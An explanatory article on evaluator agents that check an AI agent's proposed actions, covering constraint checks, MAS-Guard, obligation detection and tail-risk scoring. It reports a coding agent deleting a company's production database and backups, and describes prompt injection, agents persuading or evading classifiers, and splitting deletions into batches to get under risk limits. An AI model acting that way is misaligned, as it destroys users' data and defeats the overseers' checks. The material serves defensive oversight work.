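# AI Oversight by Specialised Evaluator Agents

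## What specialised evaluator agents are and why they are kept separate

Specialised evaluator agents are AI programs that check what another AI agent is about to do. The acting agent, which proposes and carries out actions, is usually a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files or spend money on a task that a person has set. Each evaluator judges one thing about a proposed action, such as whether it breaks a rule, and returns a verdict, but does not act itself. A fixed procedure, called the aggregation rule, then combines the verdicts of several evaluators into one decision.

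Checks need to happen before an agent acts because agents can do damage faster than a person can step in. On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of a small software company, PocketOS, along with its backups. The deletion took a single call to the cloud provider and lasted nine seconds, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents.

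### From proposal to decision

The loop begins when the acting agent describes an action without carrying it out. An evaluator can only judge what it receives. *AgentTrust* (2026), a system that intercepts agents' tool calls, has a strict format for this description: the type of action (such as deleting a file or querying a database), the tool, a plain-language summary, the parameters, and the exact command that would run.

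Each evaluator then reads the action and the history so far and returns a verdict. In *AgentTrust* the verdict is allow, warn, block or review, and it comes with a risk level, a confidence between 0 and 1 and an explanation for human readers. The action runs only if the verdict is "allow" or "warn". A "review" verdict escalates the action, which means pausing it so that a person or a more capable reviewer can decide. *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) describes a critic agent that accepts a recommendation, sends it back for revision or escalates it. When it escalates, the engineer gets the recommendation, a list of failed checks and a request for the least extra information needed to settle the matter.

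The next part is the aggregation rule, which could be a vote, a weighted score, or a veto that lets one evaluator stop an action whatever the others return. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *The Alignment Flywheel*, keep this step strictly separate from the judging. Their evaluator returns a safety score and a measure of its own uncertainty, but does not decide what happens next. A separate enforcement layer does that. If the uncertainty is too high, it halts the action and queues the case for an audit. Otherwise, it allows actions scored as safe and blocks those scored as unsafe. It also tracks how thoroughly the system has been checked on similar cases. In their example, a hospital assistant drafts a reply to a patient who wonders whether to keep taking a medicine after a possible side effect. The hospital has verified few replies of that sort, so the enforcement layer holds the draft back,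 whatever its safety score.

The decision has four possible results: the action runs, the acting agent has to revise it, a person decides, or the system blocks it. A revised action goes through the loop again as a new proposal.

### Four standpoints on one deletion

Suppose a company tells an agent to cut its storage costs, and the agent proposes to delete old database backups. It could instead move them to cheaper storage or leave them alone. The figures below are invented.

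| Option | Saving | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the old backups | $6,000 | 2% chance that someone needs a deleted backup, at a loss of $200,000 |
| Move them to cheap storage | $5,000 | None |
| Keep them where they are | $0 | None |

A retention rule also forbids deleting financial records less than seven years old.

That rule is a constraint, which means an action must satisfy it whatever the benefits. The evaluator for constraints needs to know whether any of the backups hold such records, and the table does not include that information. If any do, deletion is ruled out, even if it would save $6 million.

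A different evaluator calculates an action's expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. It weighs the saving from deletion against the 2% chance of a loss, then compares the result with the other options, including the baseline action (the cautious default, which here is to keep everything).

An average can hide how bad the worst outcomes are, so the risk evaluator looks at tail risk, which is the size and probability of those outcomes. A $200,000 loss is minor for a large firm but might put a small one out of business, even though the expected value is the same for both.

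The escalation evaluator judges who should decide. It might send the deletion to a person because nobody can undo it, or because the agent cannot tell what the backups contain.

The main alternative to separate verdicts is a shared world model, a single set of beliefs about how the world works that several agents update and use to predict consequences. The agents would predict the results of deleting, moving or keeping the backups, and judge each option by those predictions.

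### The reasons for separation

This design separates checking from acting, and it also divides the checking among evaluators with different standpoints. The arguments for these two separations differ, and most of the literature argues for the first.

Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* set out an early version of this design in February 2023. (Davidad's Open Agency Architecture is a separate proposal that relies on a world model.) In an open agency, generative models propose many plans, a range of critics help people choose among them, and other agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and schedules. Drexler contrasts this with a unitary agent, which holds its own goals, makes its own plans, possibly in a form that nobody can read, and acts on them. He gives several reasons for preferring an open agency. Components pass plans to one another, so the plans exist outside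 any single model, where others can inspect them. Components receive goals as prompts for bounded tasks, so none has a long-held goal to defend against change. Imperfect alignment methods also do more good in a system where one failure does not decide the whole outcome.

Drexler also argues that nobody who builds a factory or develops a drug merges the planning, the work and the auditing into one opaque process, because accountability depends on keeping them separate. The same large model could still fill every role, since Drexler writes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence".

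One commenter argued that a designer could give a unitary agent the same budgets, readable plans and human gates, and that a system of well-behaved parts can still drift somewhere bad as a whole, as companies full of decent people sometimes do. That seems right, but it disputes how many agents a safe system needs, not whether the gates are valuable. Another commenter doubted that choosing among proposals conveys much about what the chooser wants. Picking one plan out of four billion conveys only 32 bits, while a plan for a serious task runs to kilobytes. Repeated feedback on pairs of drafts would convey far more for the same amount of reading. On that argument, "revise" is a more useful verdict than a bare yes or no.

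In *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment* (2023), the alignment researcher Seth Herd turned the idea into a procedure for language model agents. Before the agent acts on a plan, the system calls a fresh instance of a language model that took no part in the planning. It prompts that instance to estimate how likely the plan is to achieve its goal and to identify the ways it could fail and its worst possible side effect. Further instances estimate the likelihood of each bad outcome, and an algorithm averages their estimates. If severity and likelihood exceed set thresholds, the system consults a human. It can also have the plan revised.

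Herd's main reason for keeping reviewers separate is independence. Like newcomers to a committee, they have not absorbed the planner's reasoning, and a planner that wanted to cause harm would have to deceive several of them. Separate safety reviewers also add little cost, because developers already want a check of the same form on whether a plan will work. Herd acknowledges three weaknesses: reviewers have the blind spots of the models they run on, a bias or planted instruction in the plan's description still reaches them, and developers will feel pressure to weaken a reviewer that vetoes too much. According to Herd, internal review alone is not reliable enough for an agent that runs without supervision.

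*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) starts from what a harmful act requires. To leak a secret, an agent needs private data, exposure to instructions from an untrusted source, and a channel to the outside. Instructions on a malicious web page can cause an agent with all three to leak the secret. Dividing them among agents so that none has all three forces the secret to cross an interface between agents, where a check can log or stop it. For the backups, this would mean that the agent that plans the deletion has no storage credentials, and the agent that has them acts only on an approved plan.

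Hyland and colleagues also argue that narrow checks are easier to verify. A tester can establish whether a component turns a given class of inputs into a permitted class of outputs, which is far less work than certifying everything a general model might do. But they concede that guarantees for the parts do not add up to a guarantee for the whole. Suppose one agent is approved to copy old backups to cheap storage, and another is approved to delete duplicates from expensive storage. Each action passes its own check, but if the copying stopped halfway, the deletion destroys the only complete set. Their position paper has no experiment comparing the two kinds of system, and they list benchmarks for that comparison among the open problems.

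Malomgré and Simoens add an engineering reason for keeping evaluators separate. When safe behaviour is built into the acting agent, developers who discover a new failure may have to retrain or withdraw the whole agent. With a separate evaluator, they can often correct the evaluator without changing the agent.

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, come closest to arguing that rules and benefits should go to different evaluators. They object that in most agents a single policy, the function that picks the next action, merges reasoning about what achieves the goal with reasoning about what is permissible. They name four harms that result. Nobody can see the grounds for a decision. Norms that exist only implicitly in the policy tend to fail in unfamiliar situations. People affected by a decision have no explicit rule to challenge.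 Testers have to examine the entire policy because they cannot isolate the part that handles norms.

Their hypothetical example is a therapy assistant with a rule to protect private data. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves, and the assistant does nothing because raising an alarm would reveal the patient's location. Because the rules are in a separate module, a human adviser can identify the missing one, a duty to report foreseeable harm, and rank it above privacy. The example is a good argument for separating constraints from expected value, but a weaker one for separating expected value from risk, which the design of Jahn and colleagues keeps in one module.

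### The case for one general judge

The rival view is that one capable model, separate from the acting agent, should make the whole judgement. This is simpler because there is one prompt to maintain, one verdict to read and no aggregation rule to get wrong. A general judge can also see how the standpoints affect each other. *AgentDoG2* (2026) includes instructions for such a judge to weigh authorisation, likely consequences and risk together, and not to treat an action as unsafe just because it involves a sensitive tool or follows a suspicious event. An evaluator that checks only the retention rule would approve deleting eight-year-old backups, and would not consider that moving them achieves most of the saving without the danger.

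Hyland and colleagues partly accept this, and would use a single system where a task depends on unified context and each step builds on the last. There is also some evidence that extra judges add little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that the best single model matched or beat a panel of nine, because the models made the same mistakes on the same items. But all nine judges answered the same question, so the result is stronger evidence against duplicating judges than against dividing the work among them.

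Anthropic runs a general judge at scale in Claude Code, its coding agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether to allow each potentially harmful action by considering block rules, then exceptions, then the user's intent. The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to allow an action. In tests, the classifier did worse on actions that overstepped the user's wishes when it could read the explanations and tool results. This gives some support to Herd's idea of a reviewer who takes no part in the planning. It also qualifies the claim that a general judge sees the whole case, because this one covers every standpoint but reads only part of the record.

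Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers clicked through approval prompts in a test environment. The testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89% of the same commands. This shows that one judge can beat inattentive approval, but it does not show how one judge would compare with four specialists.

The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. It also failed to block the harmful action in 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's words as permission for the action. A separate evaluator for consent might do better on that question, but Anthropic reports no test of one. The backup agent would expose this weakness, because an instruction to cut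 storage costs does not settle whether the agent may delete the old backups. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

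## Checking an action against constraints

A constraint usually starts as a sentence in a policy written for people. Pasting the policy into an AI agent's instructions and relying on the agent to follow it is simple but works badly. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a customer-service agent at a simulated airline and found that 66.3% of the changes it made to bookings and other records broke the airline's policy. The most common violation was going ahead without the customer's confirmation. For an evaluator to do better, someone must first turn each sentence of the policy into a check with a definite verdict.

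### From a written policy to a check

In NOMOS, a language model reads the policy and drafts rules, choosing each rule's condition from a fixed list prepared by a person. Ordinary code then checks every tool call against the rules, in microseconds and without a model. For instance, the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks the flight-changing tool whenever the booking is in basic economy. The code takes its facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, so the acting agent cannot get a call through by claiming that the customer approved it.

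A rule can be a prohibition, which blocks an action while a condition holds, or a precondition, which blocks it until a condition holds. If the fact needed to check the condition is missing, a prohibition lets the action through but a precondition stops it, so NOMOS favours preconditions for rules about confirmation and authorisation.

The model's draft rules are not safe to enforce as they stand. A retail policy required agents to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating, so every tool would have stayed blocked. Structural faults appeared in 29 of the 79 draft rules for the airline and 7 of the 53 for the retailer. Simple code can find such faults by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their parameters.

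A rule can be well formed but wrong, and a check of its form will not find the error. A telecom policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the compiled rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rule against old conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in the successful conversations.

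A clause left out of the translation is harder to notice, because the missing rule never blocks anything. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore tests for coverage (every requirement has a rule) as well as faithfulness (every rule matches its requirement). To test faithfulness, a model that has not seen the policy describes each rule in plain English, and the system compares the description with the original sentence. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) uses a similar back-translation, and a person reviews suspicious rules before the policy takes effect. These checks don't help much when the policy itself is vague. According to *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), ambiguous wording can produce incomplete or wrong rules, so high-stakes rules still need human oversight.

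With ten compiled rules, the share of the airline agent's changes that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. The agent made only a third as many changes but completed more of its tasks (47.6%, up from 39.2%), although a gain of that size could be chance. At the retailer, the violation rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%, and about half of the remaining violations were of two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule.

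### What code can decide and what needs a model

The checks in NOMOS are deterministic, meaning that code runs them and always returns the same verdict on the same facts. Code can check whether a tool is on the permitted list, whether one agent may send messages to another, whether a message has the right format, or whether an amount exceeds a limit. A semantic check, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, needs a model to interpret content or purpose. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) recommends making the boundary between deterministic and semantic checks explicit, so that each rule is assigned to the mechanism that suits it.

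Models make mistakes on questions that code would get right. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge 159 of the changes that their code had checked. Its verdict differed from the code's on 77 of them, and in 30 of those it got facts in the record wrong. Four times it treated a booking made 23 hours earlier as having missed a 24-hour cancellation window. Most of the other disagreements were about the policy's confirmation clause, which had reasonable readings besides the one the code used.

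Checks written in code fail in a different way, by blocking legitimate work. In a simulated workplace chat, Yu and colleagues used a rule that let the agent act only on channels, people and links that the user had named. The rule stopped every attack, but the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Much of the legitimate work involved links and channels that the agent found by reading, and the rule blocked these along with the malicious ones.

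*GuardAgent* (2024) was an early way to combine the two. A guard model writes checking code for each request and then runs it. Its accuracy was above 98% on a test of access control for healthcare agents and above 83% on a test of safety rules for web agents. But the model translates the rules into code again for each request, so it could make a mistake on any of them, and nobody can review the code in advance.

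*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relies less on a model when checking an action. A model writes a policy for each task before the acting agent starts, and code enforces it. For a task such as emailing Alice a summary of some notes, the code ensures that the agent reads the notes first and sends only one email, to Alice. If those conditions are met, a model then judges, yes or no, whether the email is a faithful summary. If an attacker fools the model, the email still goes only to Alice. Tiffany and colleagues also estimated the worst case, in which an attacker controls the acting agent and every model check returns "yes". The rest of the policy still ruled out 93–95% of attacks on a benchmark of short tasks and 62–85% on one of longer tasks.

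### The retention rule as a check

Code can easily check part of the seven-year retention rule for financial records by comparing dates. A backup made eight years ago cannot contain a record from last year, so code can clear it for deletion whatever is inside. A backup made three years ago might contain recent invoices. If the company's backup catalogue labels each backup by its contents, code can look up the label. Otherwise, a model has to read the files and judge whether any are financial records. Payroll files and signed contracts are arguable cases, which the company would do better to settle in the policy than leave to the model.

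A prohibition on deleting a backup if the catalogue lists recent financial records in it would still let the agent delete any backup that nobody had catalogued. A precondition that blocks every deletion until a date comparison or a scan has cleared the backup would protect the uncatalogued ones too.

The rule must also account for how the tools work. Moving a backup to cheap storage means copying it and then deleting the original, so a rule that blocks the delete command would also block this safer option. The company would have to decide whether the rule protects every copy of a record or only the last one.

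### MAS-Guard

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) combines deterministic and semantic checks in one system, which works for a single agent or several working together. It has a local layer inside each agent's loop and a system layer between agents.

The local layer has three experts, each a prompt for one narrow judgement. Each runs only on eligible events, which avoids unnecessary model calls. Two experts check for prompt injection (malicious instructions in what the agent reads), one in the user's messages and the other in tool results, and block what they find. The third runs on calls to any tool not explicitly defined as read-only. It checks whether the action serves the user's task and requires the user's confirmation if it does not. All three run on Google's Gemma 4 26B, whatever model the acting agent uses, so the model that proposes an action never checks it.

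The expert on tool calls does not check a call's details or the application's rules, and it allows ambiguous cases. It would probably allow the backup agent's deletion, because deleting backups serves the task of cutting storage costs.

Rules of that kind belong in the system layer. For each role, the application's owner writes an agent charter, a short contract that sets out:

- the role's purpose
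- the message formats it may receive and send
- content and topics that are off limits
- the capabilities it may use, such as internet access

A configuration called the control plane assigns the charters to running agents and lists which agents may communicate. It also sets whether each violation leads to feedback so that the agent can revise, a request for the user's approval, or a block. If checks return different verdicts, the strictest applies. Code checks the routes, formats and capabilities, and a model checks the topics. The owner could list the deletion of recent financial records as a prohibited topic in the storage agent's charter. But a charter has no field for comparing dates, so the model would have to work out whether a record falls within the seven-year period unless the owner added a rule in code.

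Kachuee and colleagues tested MAS-Guard on six benchmarks. ACIArena, TAMAS, AgentLeak and OmniLeak involve several agents, while OverThink and Agent Security Bench (ASB) involve one. The attacks include prompt injection, memory poisoning, impersonation, collusion between agents, privacy leakage and reasoning slowdown. The acting models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B and SpaceXAI's Grok-4.3.

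A guard that blocked everything would stop every attack, so the tests also included harmless tasks. To meet the utility criterion, the guarded agent's score on these tasks had to be at or above the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for the unguarded agent's score. MAS-Guard met this criterion with all three models.

| Acting model | Attack success, unguarded | Attack success, guarded | Harmless-task score, unguarded | Harmless-task score, guarded |
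|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.1% | 4.8% | 50.0% | 48.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 30.6% | 4.2% | 50.7% | 50.2% |
| Grok-4.3 | 30.9% | 8.8% | 59.0% | 58.4% |

With GPT-5.6-Terra, the three closest of the eight rival defences let 8.2% to 10.6% of attacks succeed, and all three failed the utility criterion.

### What each kind of check contributed

Kachuee and colleagues also ran an ablation, removing parts of the system to see what each one contributes. The table shows attack success rates for GPT-5.6-Terra, overall and on four of the benchmarks. "Semantic checks" here means only the checks of charter topics, although the local experts also rely on a model.

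| Checks switched on | All six | ACIArena | AgentLeak | ASB | OverThink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 24.0% | 23.1% | 44.6% | 34.5% |
| Deterministic only | 26.4% | 22.3% | 22.8% | 44.7% | 33.4% |
| Semantic only | 21.7% | 12.0% | 5.7% | 36.6% | 34.6% |
| Local experts only | 7.8% | 23.8% | 10.2% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Local experts and semantic | 5.1% | 12.0% | 4.4% | 14.2% | 0.0% |
| Everything | 4.8% | 11.0% | 5.0% | 13.2% | 0.0% |

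The local experts accounted for most of the improvement, but the overall figure overstates their contribution because more than half of the total improvement comes from OverThink, which supplies about a third of the attack cases. On ACIArena, the local experts made almost no difference, while the semantic checks halved the attack success rate. Those attacks depend on what a role is authorised to do, which an expert without the charter cannot judge. In one case from TAMAS, only the semantic check blocked a request that expanded a quiz task for one student into access to every student's records. The local experts allowed it, and the deterministic checks passed it because the message had a valid format and used a permitted capability.

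In MAS-Guard, deterministic checks alone lowered the rate by 0.7 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. These checks cover routes, formats and capabilities, and most of the attacks stayed within the permitted ones. More than half of the attack cases also came from single-agent benchmarks, which have few routes to check. In NOMOS and Sapien, code accounted for nearly all of the effect because its rules cover the details of a call, such as who receives a payment. For the backup agent, a rule that the storage agent may use the delete command would achieve little, while one that compares the backup's date with the seven-year limit could decide many cases outright.

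The paper on MAS-Guard states several limits. The design assumes nobody has compromised the software that connects the agents. If an agent is a third-party service, MAS-Guard can monitor only the messages going in and out, and cannot undo harm that has already happened inside the service. A charter that is incomplete or too permissive leaves unsafe behaviour unchecked, and one that is too strict blocks legitimate work. The success rates are not weighted by attack severity, and the researchers did not measure how well agents finish legitimate tasks while under attack.

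The tests had no user to approve actions, so every request for confirmation stopped the action. A real user might have approved some of the harmful actions. MAS-Guard lets an event through if the checks exceed a time limit, which was 45 seconds in most of the tests. For irreversible deletions, it would be safer to block the event by default.

### Required steps that the agent leaves out

All of these checks assess only actions that the agent takes or is about to take. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in Sapien, which can prevent an unauthorised call but cannot make an agent carry out a necessary one.

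Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, use "obligation" to mean an action that safety requires but the agent has not performed. In one of their examples, an agent had to add a "remember me" option to the login page of a web application. It wrote the feature, passed the functional tests and stopped. None of its steps was forbidden, but it had not made the server reject expired sessions, so an old login would keep working after it should have lapsed.

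Feng and colleagues measured how common this is in coding tasks where the agent's solution worked. With the model GLM-5.3, 56.92% of the runs were unsafe because of an unfulfilled obligation and 30.00% because of a forbidden action, with some runs in both groups. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 45.60% and 33.52%. The exact split is somewhat uncertain because a model assigned the labels, and insecure code can often be described either as something done badly or as something left out. The tasks also came from a benchmark designed to expose security flaws, so the rates are weak evidence about agents in general.

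The researchers then built ObligationBench, a test of whether guard models (models that monitor agents for unsafe behaviour) can find what an agent has left undone. It contains 240 records of real agent runs on software tasks. Half of the runs ended with one to five unfulfilled obligations, and half with none. GPT-5.6-Sol drafted the labels, and two experienced engineers corrected them. A guard model receives the task and the full record, and must list every unfulfilled obligation.

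None of the 14 existing models did well. Claude Opus 4.8 found the largest share of the obligations, 48.97%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest rate of complete and correct lists, 10.00%. Three models trained specifically as guards did worse than most general models and found at most 5.60% of the obligations. Llama Guard 3, one of the three, reported none. Among five general models studied more closely, the share found fell from 58.33% when a run had one obligation to 23.56% when it had five. The models also missed more when the agent had taken many further steps after an obligation arose.

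Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 40,000 synthetic examples. The resulting model, ObligationGuard, found 57.52% of the obligations, up from 15.34% before training, and gave a complete and correct list in 21.67% of cases. In 13 of the 120 clean runs, it reported an obligation where none remained.

Another experiment tested whether guidance from a guard model makes a coding agent safer. The agent worked on 186 tasks, and when it first tried to finish each one, the guard model told it what was still missing. Without guidance, 6.5% of its solutions were both working and secure. A general reminder to recheck for safety problems raised this to 8.1%, guidance from Claude Opus 4.8 to 12.4%, and guidance from ObligationGuard to 15.1%. The share of working solutions barely changed. Even so, 20 of the 39 solutions that had worked but were unsafe stayed that way. GPT-5.6-Sol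 wrote the training examples and the draft labels, and also judged which answers matched, which may favour ObligationGuard on the benchmark. The gain on the coding tasks is better evidence because it rests on functional and security tests.

The timing in that experiment is useful for designing an evaluator. Some obligations can become preconditions for a later command. For example, the backup agent must verify a copy before it deletes the original, so the evaluator can enforce verification by checking for it when the agent proposes the delete command. But suppose the agent also has to remove its temporary storage credentials when the work is over. No later command depends on this, so the evaluator has to treat the agent's report that it has finished as a proposed action and check it like any other.

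Code can also work out which required actions are missing if the policy is precise enough. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) does this for a car's voice assistant. One rule requires the assistant to close any window more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. The code reads the window positions, simulates the proposed action and returns the exact commands the assistant still has to issue.

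On a hidden test of 30 tasks, the assistant succeeded in all three attempts at 53.3% of them, compared with 50.0% for the organisers' baseline. It succeeded at least once on 80.0%, compared with 66.7%. Each attempt used more than four times as many tokens as the baseline, and each turn took 19.2 seconds instead of 3.2, a long wait for a driver. The system was weakest on ambiguous requests. Code could check whether the assistant had asked the driver a question and received a "yes", but not whether it should have asked.

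## Weighing an action's expected value and its risk

An action can satisfy every rule and still be a bad idea. After the proposal to delete the old backups passes the date check, it still has to pass the value and risk evaluators.

The two evaluators share most of their inputs but return different results:

| | Value evaluator | Risk evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | Every option, including the baseline, with its possible outcomes, their probabilities and their values | The same outcomes and probabilities, whether anyone can reverse the damage, and the largest loss the company will accept |
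| Returns | The expected value of each option and its lead over the next best | The average result in the worst cases, and a block if this is beyond the limit |

The values have to be in the same unit, such as dollars. If nobody is willing to put a price on a harm, such as the loss of a patient's records, it is better to make avoiding that harm a constraint.

### The arithmetic for the backups

The expected value of an action with n possible outcomes is

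EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

where each p is the probability of an outcome and each v is its value. For deleting the backups, this gives:

EV = 6,000 − 0.02 × 200,000 = +$2,000

An evaluator would approve deleting the backups if it compared deletion only with keeping everything. Moving the backups to cheap storage is worth $5,000, so the evaluator needs the full list of options, including ones the acting agent did not propose.

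A common measure of tail risk is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result in the worst few percent of cases. For the worst 5%, the formula is

CVaR = (1 / 0.05) × ∫ Q(u) du, for u from 0 to 0.05

where Q(u) is the result at position u when all cases are in order from worst to best. For deletion, the worst 5% consists of the 2% of cases in which someone needs a backup, leaving the company $194,000 worse off, and another 3% in which nothing goes wrong:

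CVaR = (0.02 × −194,000 + 0.03 × 6,000) / 0.05 = −$74,000

If the company will not accept an average loss above $50,000 in the worst 5% of cases, the risk evaluator blocks the deletion despite its positive expected value. Moving the backups yields $5,000 in every case, including the worst 5%.

A different definition of CVaR gives the wrong answer here. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the mean of all outcomes at or below a cut-off, where the cut-off is the lowest outcome whose cumulative probability reaches 5%. The two definitions agree when outcomes vary smoothly. But the disaster in this example has a 2% probability, so the cumulative probability does not reach 5% until the +$6,000 outcome. Every outcome is at or below that cut-off, so the formula returns the expected value, +$2,000. A risk evaluator that used it would allow the deletion.

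The choice of 5% also affects the verdict. The worst 10% of cases average −$34,000, which is within the limit, while the worst 2% average −$194,000. The company should therefore set the percentage and the limit together, before it sees any proposals.

### Tail risk over a whole task

An agent can easily get around a limit on each action, even by accident. For example, the agent might delete the backups in ten batches, each saving $600 with a 2% chance of a $20,000 loss. The worst 5% of cases for each batch average −$7,400, so every batch passes a $50,000 limit. But if one lawsuit would require all the batches, the company has taken on the same risk as deleting them all at once, which the evaluator would have blocked.

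One remedy is to set a risk budget for the whole task, as *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does. Before each step, its system samples several outputs the agent might produce, scores their risk using rules and a model's judgement, and averages the highest scores, with extra weight on the worst. It then compares this tail average with what is left of the budget, which shrinks as completed steps use it up. If the step is too risky, the system rejects it and the agent tries another. After a few failures, the system ends the task with a safe reply. In the backup example, a $50,000 budget would run out at the seventh batch if each batch's tail average were deducted from it.

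Pan and colleagues tested whether the focus on the tail matters by replacing it with a plain average. On Agent Security Bench, with GPT-5.2 as the acting model and malicious instructions in the user's prompt, the share of successful attacks rose from 48.4% to 77.75%. It also rose for the other three models in the comparison. The result is hard to interpret because a plain average is never higher than the tail average of the same costs, so the same budget would be more lenient, which may explain some of the difference. Attacks also succeeded more often with the plain average than with no defence at all (69.8%), which ignoring the tail cannot explain.

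Sampling can miss rare outcomes. An outcome with a 2% probability has a 67% chance of not appearing in 20 samples. These samples also vary only what the agent might output, not what happens in the world afterwards, so nobody could learn from them whether a court will ask for a backup in two years.

### When the probability is wrong

The 2% figure is a guess, and everything depends on it:

| Chance that someone needs a backup | Expected value of deletion | Average of the worst 5% |
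|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | +$5,200 | −$10,000 |
| 1% | +$4,000 | −$34,000 |
| 2% | +$2,000 | −$74,000 |
| 3% | $0 | −$114,000 |
| 5% | −$4,000 | −$194,000 |

Deletion breaks even at a 3% chance of loss, because 3% of $200,000 is the $6,000 saved. If the true chance is 4% rather than 2%, deletion is worse than doing nothing. One extra percentage point lowers the expected value by $2,000 but the tail average by $40,000, and the $50,000 limit blocks deletion once the chance is above 1.4%.

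An evaluator can reduce the need for precise probability estimates by reporting the probability at which its verdict would change. For example, deleting backups may be better than moving them to cheap storage only if the chance of needing them is below 0.5%. It is much easier to judge whether the chance is above 0.5% than to choose between 2% and 3%.

The evaluator should test the safer option in the same way, because "no possible loss" is also an assumption. If one copy in ten were unreadable, the chance of needing a backup and not having it would be 0.2%. Moving would still be the better choice, although its expected value would fall from $5,000 to $4,600 and the worst 5% of outcomes would average −$3,000.

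### How well models estimate probabilities

Language models now do well on ordinary forecasting questions, such as who will win an election. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The comparison extrapolates from human forecasts that the institute last collected in 2024. A contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus provides more direct evidence. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

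An action evaluator needs conditional forecasts, such as what would happen if the agent deleted the backups and what would happen if it did not. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions. Experts there told him that the systems were improving but probably still behind the best humans.

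Even a good conditional forecast may not show what an action would cause. Suppose a company's records show that people rarely asked for deleted backups. If staff had deleted only the obviously useless ones, the low rate would reflect how they chose, and would be little evidence of what would happen if they deleted the rest.

Researchers can test causal forecasts in simulations by running the same world twice with one change. In a small pilot for *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts became much less accurate when the prompt included a real intervention in the simulated world. A dummy condition that changed nothing had almost no effect, so the question's wording probably didn't cause the drop.

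In *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui, 2026), ten models predicted the effects of operational changes at a company with simulated customer calls. They predicted the direction of each effect correctly but exaggerated its size. Their worst error was overestimating the number of repeat calls an AI voice agent would cause by about fivefold. If the evaluator made a fivefold error about the backups, estimating a 2% chance of needing one when the true chance was 0.4%, it would block a deletion that was within the loss limit and worth slightly more than cheap storage.

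The effects of unfamiliar changes are even harder to predict. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) tested forecasts of how simulated systems respond when someone changes their inputs. Every model did well when the future inputs repeated familiar patterns and much worse when the inputs were new. Accuracy on new inputs fell further as more inputs changed at once. An agent that reorganises a company's storage for the first time has to predict the effects of an unfamiliar change.

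### Overconfidence about success

Evaluators also have to estimate whether an action will work, for example whether a copy is complete before the agent deletes the original. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested such estimates on 100 coding tasks. One agent wrote a solution, and a second agent on the same model reviewed it and estimated the probability that it was correct.

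| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

These models are several generations old, but *Blind Spots* (2026) found the same tendency in newer ones. The newer models estimated their chance of completing a command-line task from its description, and all were overconfident, by 13 to 41 percentage points. GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B was the most.

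Kaddour and colleagues found that reviewers' overconfidence fell by up to 15 points when they were told to look for bugs instead of being asked whether the solution was correct. In one case, a reviewer with the ordinary prompt gave an incorrect fix an 85% chance of being right. With the bug-finding prompt, the reviewer noticed that a later step would drop the new data and gave the fix a 25% chance. The extra scrutiny raised the cost per solution from $0.23 to $0.52.

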